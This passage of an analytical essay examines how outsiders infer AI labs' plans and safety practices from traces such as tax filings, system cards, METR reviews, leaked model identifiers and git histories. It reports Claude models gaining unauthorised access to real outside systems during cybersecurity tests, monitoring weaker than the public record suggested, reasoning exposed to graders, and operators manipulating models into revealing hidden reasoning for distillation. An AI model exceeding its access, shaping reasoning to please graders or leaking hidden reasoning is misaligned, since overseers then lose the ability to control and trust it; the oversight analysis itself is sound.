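| 2016 | Aims to benefit "humanity as a whole" without needing a financial return, to help the world build safe AI, and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing plans |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Says that OpenAI will itself develop and responsibly deploy safe AI |
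| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts the statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |

The 2024 version was the first with no mention of safety, and it also dropped the clause about financial return. OpenAI was restructuring its for-profit arm around that time, which is an obvious reason to remove the clause. The loss of "safely" is harder to interpret. OpenAI had used almost the same short sentence in its public charter since 2018, so it did not adopt a new aim in 2024 when it stopped using the longer statement in its tax filings. None of the versions includes a safety test, team or budget, so the filings are good evidence of how OpenAI chose to describe itself but very weak evidence of what its safety staff did.

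Filings for investors can be more informative, since investors can sue over false statements. Cotra noted that Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Outsiders could not have learned this from code or job listings, but the statement did not include the measurements they would need to check it.

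### Missing and late system cards

A lab that releases a model without a system card may still have tested it. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 without one, and researchers at other labs criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card with results in August. The card did not show whether xAI had finished the tests before the launch, or whether a bad result would have stopped the launch.

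Other labs have had different reasons for missing or late documents. Google described its March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and published the model card about three weeks later. OpenAI said it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because the model was not at the frontier. Both reasons are open to dispute, but neither implies that the company skipped its tests. If a company had promised to publish a card by the release date, a missing card does show that it broke that promise, whatever tests it ran.

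Missing documentation is even weaker evidence about small developers, because so few of them write any. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 usable projects on Hugging Face and found that about 15.9% documented an evaluation and 2.2% documented risks. Among 7,902 open-source models studied in more detail, developers who reported evaluations were more likely to describe risks as well. But among 789 models on a popular leaderboard, the higher-scoring ones were less likely to have such documentation. The paper also cites an internal Hugging Face study in which people found that the risk section of a model card took the longest and was the hardest to complete, so a developer may have left it blank only because it took too much effort.

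System cards also usually accompany public releases, so a model that only a lab's staff use may not have one. Anthropic's August report covers such a model, which the company calls "Model 2". To learn about these models, outsiders depend almost entirely on what the lab decides to report, or on someone it allows to inspect them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews labs' claims about risk. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with different levels of access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report and other internal material. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion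 that the risk from automated research was low. METR said the report relied substantially on tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had summarised but not published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

The October 2026 review covered the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue aims their makers did not intend and cause a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text.

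METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That conclusion may not hold for the next model if it is more capable. METR also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

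The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one of the few comparisons of public and private evidence on the same safety practice. A company can describe its monitoring accurately and still make it seem stronger than it is by leaving out the cases where it worked badly. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of weak monitoring could help people exploit it. Outsiders have only METR's judgement to go on, and can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was than it appeared.

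However, an outside commentary, also called *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in the public version. In one, agents ran without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. In another, Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader, making that reasoning less useful for monitoring. These disclosures are probably accurate, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but they don't show how many other lapses there were.

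### METR's assessment of research speed

METR had much more access for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models itself.

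Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
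|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models, so the third row better shows how uncertain the estimate is. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the later gain.

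Including unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. METR could add the scores of internal models, dated to when most employees got access. With these included, the estimate rose to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, and a single jump became a less convincing explanation.

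METR could also compare two versions of the same statement. In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was not false, but readers could hardly have guessed from it how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning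 threshold.

Some outsiders had expected a much smaller effect. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Redwood Research, the AI safety group that employs Greenblatt, had earlier published *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which doubted that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast. By October, staff who answered informal polls put their own gain at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

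A 12-fold gain in personal productivity is easier to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress than it first seems. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, notes that progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labour *L* and compute for experiments *K*. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*LK*), so with *K* unchanged, labour must become about four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times. The match with the polls is mildly encouraging, but different assumptions about compute and labour would have given a quite different number.

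Readers can't make even a rough check like this on METR's other main conclusion, that AI causes most of the current acceleration. METR put AI's share at perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this attribution. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

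The assessment is still better evidence than a company's own summary, because METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged pressure not to criticise redactions, since doing so might jeopardise its future access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered the central finding significant despite these limits. That seems right for the claim that progress has accelerated, which has some independent support from the benchmark data, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

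### What a silent record can support

A missing record is evidence that something did not happen only if it would probably have been recorded. OpenAI had to describe its mission in its 2024 tax return, so it is fair to call the missing reference to safety an omission. xAI did not have to record its 7 July update in its prompt repository, so the lack of a commit that night was not evidence that the bot's instructions had stayed the same.

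A missing result can also mean that nobody finished the work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The company may have wanted to hide a small safety budget or keep the figures from competitors. Outsiders can say that nobody independent has verified the split, but they can't conclude from this that the safety share is low.

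A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence if it has already been shown to detect such cases. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, so the July disclosure had been incomplete without the company knowing it.

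Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is considerably better evidence than the first search provided, because the scan covered far more material and found every known case. But four cases are a small test, since a scan that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also already knew about those four when it began the wider search.

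## How to weigh traces and where inferences go wrong

How far a trace should change a belief depends on how much more often it turns up when the belief is true than when it is false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab will release its next model within 30 days, and then the model's name appears in the lab's client code. Suppose also that such a name appears in 40% of cases when a release is that near, but in only 10% of cases when it isn't. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

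Out of 100 such cases, 20 are within 30 days of a release, and a name appears in 8 of them. The other 80 are not, and a name appears in 8 of those too. Half of the 16 cases with a name therefore come shortly before a release, so the outsider should now put the chance at 50%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer using odds:

odds after = odds before × P(trace | release near) / P(trace | release not near)

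The odds before were 1 to 4 and the ratio is 4, so the odds after are even.

Now suppose a website repeats the report without looking at the code. The chance is still 50%, because the website would have copied the report whether or not a release was near. Someone who counted the copy as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 4 again and wrongly get 4 to 1, or 80%.

A second person who checks the code adds evidence, because the first report might have been fake. If false reports appear in 10% of the cases where the code contains no real name, a report turns up in 46% of cases near a release and 19% of the others. That ratio is only 2.4, so the chance that a release is near after one unverified report is 38%. Confirming that the name is in the code brings the chance back to 50%. Further confirmations of the same line of code can't raise it any higher.

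The likelihood ratio also depends on the question. A model name may be a hundred times more likely to appear in client software if the lab has a model of that name than if it doesn't, but only slightly more likely if the launch is this month rather than in three months.

### Copied reports and the early launch of Claude Sonnet 5

At the start of February 2026, a screenshot of an error log from Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models, spread on X. The log contained the identifier claude-sonnet-5@20260203, although Anthropic had announced no such model. Error logs often record whatever name the caller typed, so an entry like this may show only that someone requested a model by that name.

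A developer named Ben Taleb Jr. therefore ran a better test, described in Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (2026). He requested several models from Google's servers, including an invented one, claude-sonnet-99. The server returned error 404 for the invented name, which means that nothing exists there. It returned 403 for claude-sonnet-5 and claude-opus-4.6, which means that something exists but the caller may not use it. One invented name is a small control group, but the test would have counted against the rumour if claude-sonnet-5 had also returned 404.

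Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, within days of the test. *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (Willison, 2026) and *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (Axios, 2026) report that Sonnet 5 was released on 30 June, which was 147 days after the date in the identifier. The same server response had preceded both launches, so it was good evidence that the names were in use but very poor evidence of when customers would get the models. Between the two launches, on 17 February, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Epoch AI, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*). This may have been the model behind the leaked identifier, but the log isn't enough to tell.

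Many people nevertheless read the date in the identifier as a launch date. In *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch*, Çıtak (2026) wrote on 4 February that the model might launch on 3 February. Noqta's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Leaked*, which carries the byline "AI Bot", announced a launch on 6 February. They could have checked this reading against Opus 4.5, whose identifier contains the date 1 November 2025. By Intelligibberish's count, that model came out about ten weeks before 5 February, in late November.

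WaveSpeed's vendor blog post *Claude Sonnet 5* stated that the model "officially launched on February 3, 2026" and gave a score of 82.1% on a programming benchmark and a full list of prices. Intelligibberish had found no independent verification of that score and no source for the rumoured discount. WaveSpeed's post also listed Opus 4.5 at $15 per million input tokens, which was Anthropic's price for the older Opus 4.1. This error about a public price is a reason to be cautious about the post's claims that nobody can check yet.

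Readers easily mistake a name for a finished model because they fill in the other details of a product themselves. The remedy is to record what the trace contains separately from what someone has added to it. In this case, the trace contained a name and a number that looked like a date.

Another vendor, CometAPI, wrote that "multiple independent reports" gave the codename Fennec. Noqta said that several developers had independently found the identifier. Even if they had, their findings would corroborate only the log entry, not the launch date. CometAPI also reported 404 errors for Sonnet 5, which it took as a sign that the model was already on Google's servers, whereas in Taleb's test a 404 meant the opposite. The test is useless if people accept either response as support for a rumour.

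Reports multiply quickly because the same few accounts repeat them. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes the usual route on X, where a leaker called "leo", with more than 34,000 followers, posts a claim, an account called "Chubby" repeats it to more than 130,000, and commentators add speculation. The pattern is older than AI rumours, and *Anatomy of an Apple rumor* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013) found 33 headlines attached to one report about an iPhone event. Someone who let each headline raise the odds by a factor of just 1.5 would have raised them by a factor of about 650,000.

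To avoid this, one has to follow each report back to whoever saw the trace and count those people instead of the articles. An oddly specific figure that recurs without a source, such as the 82.1%, is a sign that the reports have a common origin. The same error is possible with calculations. Several of Nesov's compute estimates were all too high because they relied on the same assumptions about chips.

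### Authors and dates in git

Git, the program that records a repository's history, lets anyone who makes a commit choose the author's name, email address and dates. When a user asked whether this was a bug, the Git developer Nieder (2018) replied in *I can do past and feature commits. It is a bug?* that it was "an intentional capability". This capability has honest uses, such as importing old code with its original dates. But MITRE, which catalogues methods of attack on computer systems, lists false commit dates and contributors as a way to make a malicious repository look trustworthy.

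Each commit has two dates. The author date is meant to show when someone first made the change, and the commit date when someone last applied it to a repository. They can differ for innocent reasons. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) explains that rebasing, which re-applies a series of commits on top of another version, gives them new timestamps and so erases the original timing. If a lab works in private and publishes its commits in batches, both dates may differ from the day the code became public.

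Some false dates are obvious. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020) mentions that the Go programming language's history begins with a commit by Brian Kernighan dated 1972, decades before the language existed, presumably as a tribute. According to *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (2014), fewer than one timestamp in a thousand was impossible, though a few were as late as the 22nd century. This low rate suggests that accidental errors are rare, but it doesn't rule out forgery, because a forger would choose a plausible date.

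ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* takes apart a real forgery, dated 9 January 2026 (which the attacker could also have made up). The commit appears to come from Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel. GitHub chooses the profile and picture it displays by looking up the email address in the commit, so entering Rauch's address was enough to get both. The commit also opens at a web address belonging to the repository actions/checkout, although nobody had accepted it there. GitHub shares storage between a repository and other users' copies of it, known as forks, and a commit made in any fork can be opened through the original's address.

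Someone could use the same trick to plant an unreleased model's name at an address that begins with a lab's own name. The commit's identifier would not expose this, because it guarantees only that the contents are unchanged. A reader should check that the commit is on one of the lab's own branches and look for GitHub's "Verified" badge, which means the committer signed the commit with a registered key. A missing badge is not suspicious in itself, since most commits are unsigned.

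Confirming a date requires evidence from someone other than the committer. Nieder suggests signed pushes, for which the server can record the time. Outsiders seldom see those records, but they can use the time when GitHub logged a pull request, or the oldest copy in a public archive. The archived copy shows that a line was public by the time the archive saved it, but not when the lab wrote it.

### Abandoned code, silence and planted strings

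Companies build many features that they never release, because hiding unfinished code behind a switch takes little work and dropping it takes even less. Android Authority, which searches Android apps for unreleased features, includes a standard warning in its articles that the features may never reach the public. PhoneArena wrote in *Google is testing a genius new way to use Gemini on Android* that one such feature could take days, months or forever to arrive.

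Even successful finds vary widely in lead time. Indie Hackers' *Q&A with the hacker that scooped Twitter’s in-app tipping feature* reports that the developer Jane Manchun Wong found features in apps months before companies announced them, but revealed Instagram's plan to hide likes only two weeks before a public test. A reader can avoid being misled by abandoned projects by looking for steps that would be expensive or embarrassing to reverse, such as published prices or support from a partner company.

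People who find no trace of something may wrongly conclude that it doesn't exist if they forget how they could have missed the trace. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of changes to the Linux kernel, looked for the public discussion behind each commit and gave three reasons why it might find none. The matching program might have missed the discussion, it might have taken place before the researchers' email collection began, or the developers might have worked in private. Only in the third case was the missing discussion evidence about the developers. The same three explanations are possible when someone searches a lab's code for a model name and finds nothing, so they should first test the search on a name known to be there.

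Finding no trace usually deserves less weight than finding one. In the example at the start of this section, no name appears in 60% of cases near a release and in 90% of the others. The ratio of these two rates is two thirds, so finding no name lowers the chance of a release only from 20% to about 14%.

Strings can also be deliberately false. Fortune (2017) relayed reports that Apple employees had tried to mislead even their own colleagues about new products. Outsiders can invent evidence more easily than employees can. Blockchain.News' *Benchmark Accuracy Controversy* (2026), an automated summary and so a weak source, relays a complaint by business professor Ethan Mollick that many viral "leaks" of test scores are fabricated images whose numbers don't match real results.

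Careless strings are probably more common than planted ones. A programmer may type a guess at the next version's name into a test, and a reader may later mistake it for a plan. For either kind, it helps to ask who could have put the string there and what would break if it were wrong.

### Selective memory

People remember the leaks that came true, partly because leakers and news sites remind them. Engadget's *2013 Rumor Retrospective* (2013) discussed a claim by the Apple news site 9to5Mac that "All the leaks were right" that year. A site that reviews its own leaks has an obvious interest in counting them favorably.

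Counting every rumour in a fixed period gives a different impression. In *Of 74 iPhone rumors posted since July 24, 78% were bogus*, Elmer-DeWitt (2011) found only about 16 that were not bogus. Birchtree's *How Accurate are Apple Rumors?* checked all 22 new rumours that MacRumors posted in January 2021 and found, 14 months later, that 15 (68%) had been exactly right, although with so few cases the margin of error runs from about 47% to 84%. An accuracy figure depends heavily on which rumours someone counts and how long they wait, so these two results don't show that Apple rumours improved. The first covers the weeks around a single launch, while the second allowed more than a year for the rumours to come true.

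Ranking sources by accuracy only partly helps in judging their claims. In November 2020, AppleTrack's *Apple November 10 event leaderboard update* gave accuracy figures from 54.3% to 88.9%. A leaker could raise their figure by repeating safe predictions, and a good record on easy claims is little help in judging a surprising one.

### The kinds of trace compared

The table summarises how each kind of trace has performed. The lead times run from when outsiders can first see the trace to the release. They are only a rough guide, because each is based on a handful of cases, mostly ones where the prediction came true.

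| Trace | Shows well | Shows badly | Typical lead time | Ease of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Parts of the architecture | Model size, training, launch date | About three months (one case) | Hard in a lab's own repository |
| Names in clients and logs | That a name is in use | Quality, launch date, what will carry the name | None to five months | Easy in a screenshot, harder in public code |
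| Config files and weights | Architecture, size, ancestry | Training data and compute | Usually none | Hard once others can run the model |
| Tokenizers and outputs | Maker of an anonymous model | Size, quality, most training documents | Days | Moderate, since a maker can borrow a tokenizer |
| Chips, power and prices | Rough upper limits on compute | Compute used for one model | Usually none | Hard for buildings, easy for stated figures |
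| Job postings | That a programme exists | Its scale, timing and earliest stage | Months | Easy for the lab, hard for others |
| Research papers | What a lab has tried | What its next model will use | Four to eight months | Hard |
| Policy pages and legal filings | What a company promises or declares | What its staff do | Usually none | Hard, and legally risky in a filing |

### Saving a trace and asking the lab

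A trace can disappear within hours, so the first job is to save it. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, explains how to handle online evidence of serious crimes. According to AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol*, its principles include keeping material authentic and documenting everyone who has handled it. For a commit or a web page, this means saving the whole page instead of a screenshot, recording the address, time and method, and calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can't show that the file was originally genuine, so it also helps to have a public archive save its own copy.

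Under the manual, investigators must check separately whether a recording is authentic and whether what someone says in it is true. The leaked Sonnet 5 log needed the same two checks, because the identifier could be real even if the launch date was wrong. The manual also warns against using leaked passwords or deception to reach restricted material.

A second trace is most useful when it could not be wrong for the same reason as the first. Two screenshots of the same log share all its weaknesses. A name in a client and a new kernel in a separate library come from different people's work, so a single joke or typo is unlikely to explain both.

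Asking the lab is also worthwhile, preferably after saving the evidence, since the question may prompt someone to delete it. Labs often don't comment. Anthropic had not commented on the Sonnet 5 leak by 5 February, and DeepSeek did not comment on MODEL1. A company that never discusses unreleased products would stay silent whether the rumour was true or false, so its silence shouldn't change the estimate of how likely the rumour is, though a specific correction or confirmation can change it a great deal.

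The Prompt Bench's *Release Radar* (2026) follows several of these practices. It dates each claim about a coming model, labels it "Confirmed", "Strong signal" or "Speculation", and logs every change of label. It does not count anonymous insiders or reposts as primary sources. But its labels are not probabilities, so if 60% of the claims labeled "Strong signal" came true, nobody could say whether the label had been too confident or too cautious.

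### How to score predictions made from traces

There appears to be no public, scored record of predictions about AI labs made from traces or leaks. The nearest thing is the annual State of AI Report, which has graded 69 of its own general forecasts about AI from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Publishing the misses is unusual and valuable, but the hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were, and these forecasts didn't depend on traces.

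Prediction markets record probabilities in advance. Manifold, for example, has run monthly markets on which models will come out. But a market price combines traces with everything else traders know. The Information reported in December 2025 that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. That raised suspicions that the bettors had inside information, although they may have been lucky or good at reading public clues.

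To build a proper record, someone would choose a fixed set of repositories, apps and model lists, and log every new model name that appeared in them over a year or more. Including even the dull names would prevent selective memory. For each name, forecasters would record their estimated chance of a release within 30 days, both before and after seeing the trace. They would also need to track periods when no name appeared, to measure how much more common names are before a release than at other times.

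The rules have to define a release in advance. *Which months will Google OR OpenAI OR Anthropic release a new LLM*, another market question, counts a preview only if people can use it without individual approval. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 was released in July 2026 rather than in June, when it was only in limited preview. The question also excludes anonymous models until a company claims them. A record would also need a rule for names that change, or the Sonnet 5 identifier could count as a success because Sonnet 4.6 came out in February.

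Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose ten model names appear in public traces and a forecaster gives each model a 50% chance of release within 30 days. The forecaster scores 0.25 however many are released. If five come out in time, someone who ignored the names and stayed at 20% scores 0.34, so reading the traces helped. If only two come out, staying at 20% scores 0.16, so reading the traces made the forecasts worse.

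Ten names would be too few to rely on. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take around a hundred, and several traces of one model would have to count as one case because they succeed or fail together. The major labs don't release enough models for anyone to collect that many quickly. Including smaller models and new app features would speed up collection, but the measured rate might then be less applicable to the flagship models that most people want to predict.

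## How labs limit what outsiders can infer

Labs can leave fewer traces or make the remaining ones harder to interpret. Most measures that do this have another stated or likely purpose, such as preventing theft. The table groups the main measures by what outsiders lose.

| Measure | What outsiders lose | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Code released as one commit | Earlier versions, dates and authors | Usually none |
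| Codenames and anonymous tests | The link between a model and its maker or product | Seldom stated |
| Fewer output scores | Evidence of a model's width and knowledge dates | Preventing copying |
| Hidden reasoning text | The steps a model took to its answer | Preventing copying and misuse |
| Delayed papers | Early evidence of methods | Competition |
| Internal compartments | Staff who know enough to leak | Security |
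| Takedown requests | Copies of exposed material | Copyright |
| Contract terms | Permission to test and publish | Protecting the service |

### Code history, names and scores

A lab that develops a program privately can publish the finished files in a single commit. OpenAI uploaded a whole folder of gpt-oss weights this way. When the files are code, outside contributors can't look up why a line is there or which change introduced a bug. A single commit is poor evidence of secrecy, because it also saves a company from checking years of history for passwords. It hides only the work that came before it, so later public updates can still reveal what a lab is doing. Developers found MODEL1 because DeepSeek kept updating FlashMLA in public.

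Codenames let staff and software refer to a model without revealing the name the lab will sell it under. Labs still used them widely in 2026, as the names in Antigravity show. But having two names for one model can confuse colleagues as well as outsiders. Anonymous testing also hides the maker, which may help a lab get opinions unaffected by its reputation. Testers identified Ox Alpha's maker within three days, so the anonymity can be brief. While the maker is hidden, users can't know which company receives their text.

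Labs can also limit the information their interfaces return. If an interface reports only the few highest token scores but lets users add a bonus to chosen tokens, a user can still push each lower-scoring token to the top and read its score. The provider can prevent this by ignoring the bonus when it reports scores, or by not reporting scores at all. OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces after researchers used scores to measure models' hidden widths. Developers who used the scores to judge a model's confidence also lost some of that information.

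### Hidden reasoning text

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Commercial interfaces usually show customers only a summary of these steps, and in autumn 2026 two labs tightened their protection of the full text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that the company traced back to early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden text, without breaking any encryption. Such text can help others copy a model's capabilities through distillation.

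OpenAI described its defences in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that one program scans the instructions a model sends to outside tools for hidden reasoning. If a customer edits an earlier message, the interface also discards the reasoning that followed it, so nobody can reframe the conversation and ask the model to explain that reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers may still find methods that OpenAI did not test.

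Anthropic reported a similar improvement on 12 October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that distillers harvest around 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic can presumably count only the distillers it has detected, so the actual reduction may be smaller.

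Defenses against extraction also affect ordinary customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, but that the company may charge for legitimate requests it blocks. If the rate were just under 0.1% of requests, a customer who sent a million could have nearly a thousand wrongly blocked.

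When labs hide a model's reasoning text, outside researchers lose evidence about how the model reaches its answers, and sometimes about hidden instructions that it repeats while reasoning. Labs say they hide the text to prevent distillation, and OpenAI has some evidence that this helps. O'Shei relays an experiment in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries. This is a reason to keep the full text from distillers, but it doesn't show that a lab must also keep it from researchers whose identity it has checked.

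### Delayed papers and internal compartments

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind most of today's language models.

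A six-month embargo would remove much of the advance warning that outsiders can get from papers. DeepSeek's mHC paper came out almost four months before V4, but under such an embargo it would have come out about two months after.

Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes the embargo's aim as keeping rivals such as OpenAI from profiting from Google's latest work. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Competition explains the second kind less well, because a rival could learn little from it about Google's methods, and withholding it deprives users of a warning. The chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai objected that the restrictions would slow innovation. Outsiders can't easily check whether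 the embargo was still in force in 2026, because a withheld paper leaves no public trace.

OpenAI's internal restrictions became public in July 2025, again through the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they are cleared to work on. Staff who worked on the model o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

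SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays the claim that the effort accelerated after DeepSeek released a rival model that January. OpenAI told the newspaper that the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to one incident. Both accounts may be true, and neither suggests that OpenAI was trying to stop outsiders from reading its public code. The compartments did not keep the name GPT-5.6 out of the Codex logs, where it had appeared by May 2026.

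The compartments made work harder for some staff. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* quotes one person who told the newspaper, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the system.

AI tools create another difficulty, because a coding assistant trained on all of a company's code could repeat one team's secrets to another. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting how often each secret appears in the training data and adding random noise during training. Compared with using all the data, selecting examples this way allowed about eight times less noise and reduced the model's error measure by about 7.5%. The method protects a secret's contents but assumes that colleagues may know it exists, whereas a lab with an unannounced model may need to keep the project's existence secret.

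### Takedowns and contract terms

US copyright law lets the owner of exposed code ask a website to remove copies, and a site that complies promptly is protected from liability. Anthropic used such requests after the Claude Code exposure, but the code had already spread widely. A takedown removes the copies that are easiest to find, but not those people have already downloaded. It also doesn't cover facts readers have learned from the code, because copyright protects only the text. A broad request can remove copies of code the company published deliberately. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, so a request can confirm that the material is genuine.

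Contract terms discourage people from testing a model at all. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict reverse engineering and the use of outputs to build competing models. These terms can't bind someone who never accepted them, and they have limited effect on people who use false identities. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own.

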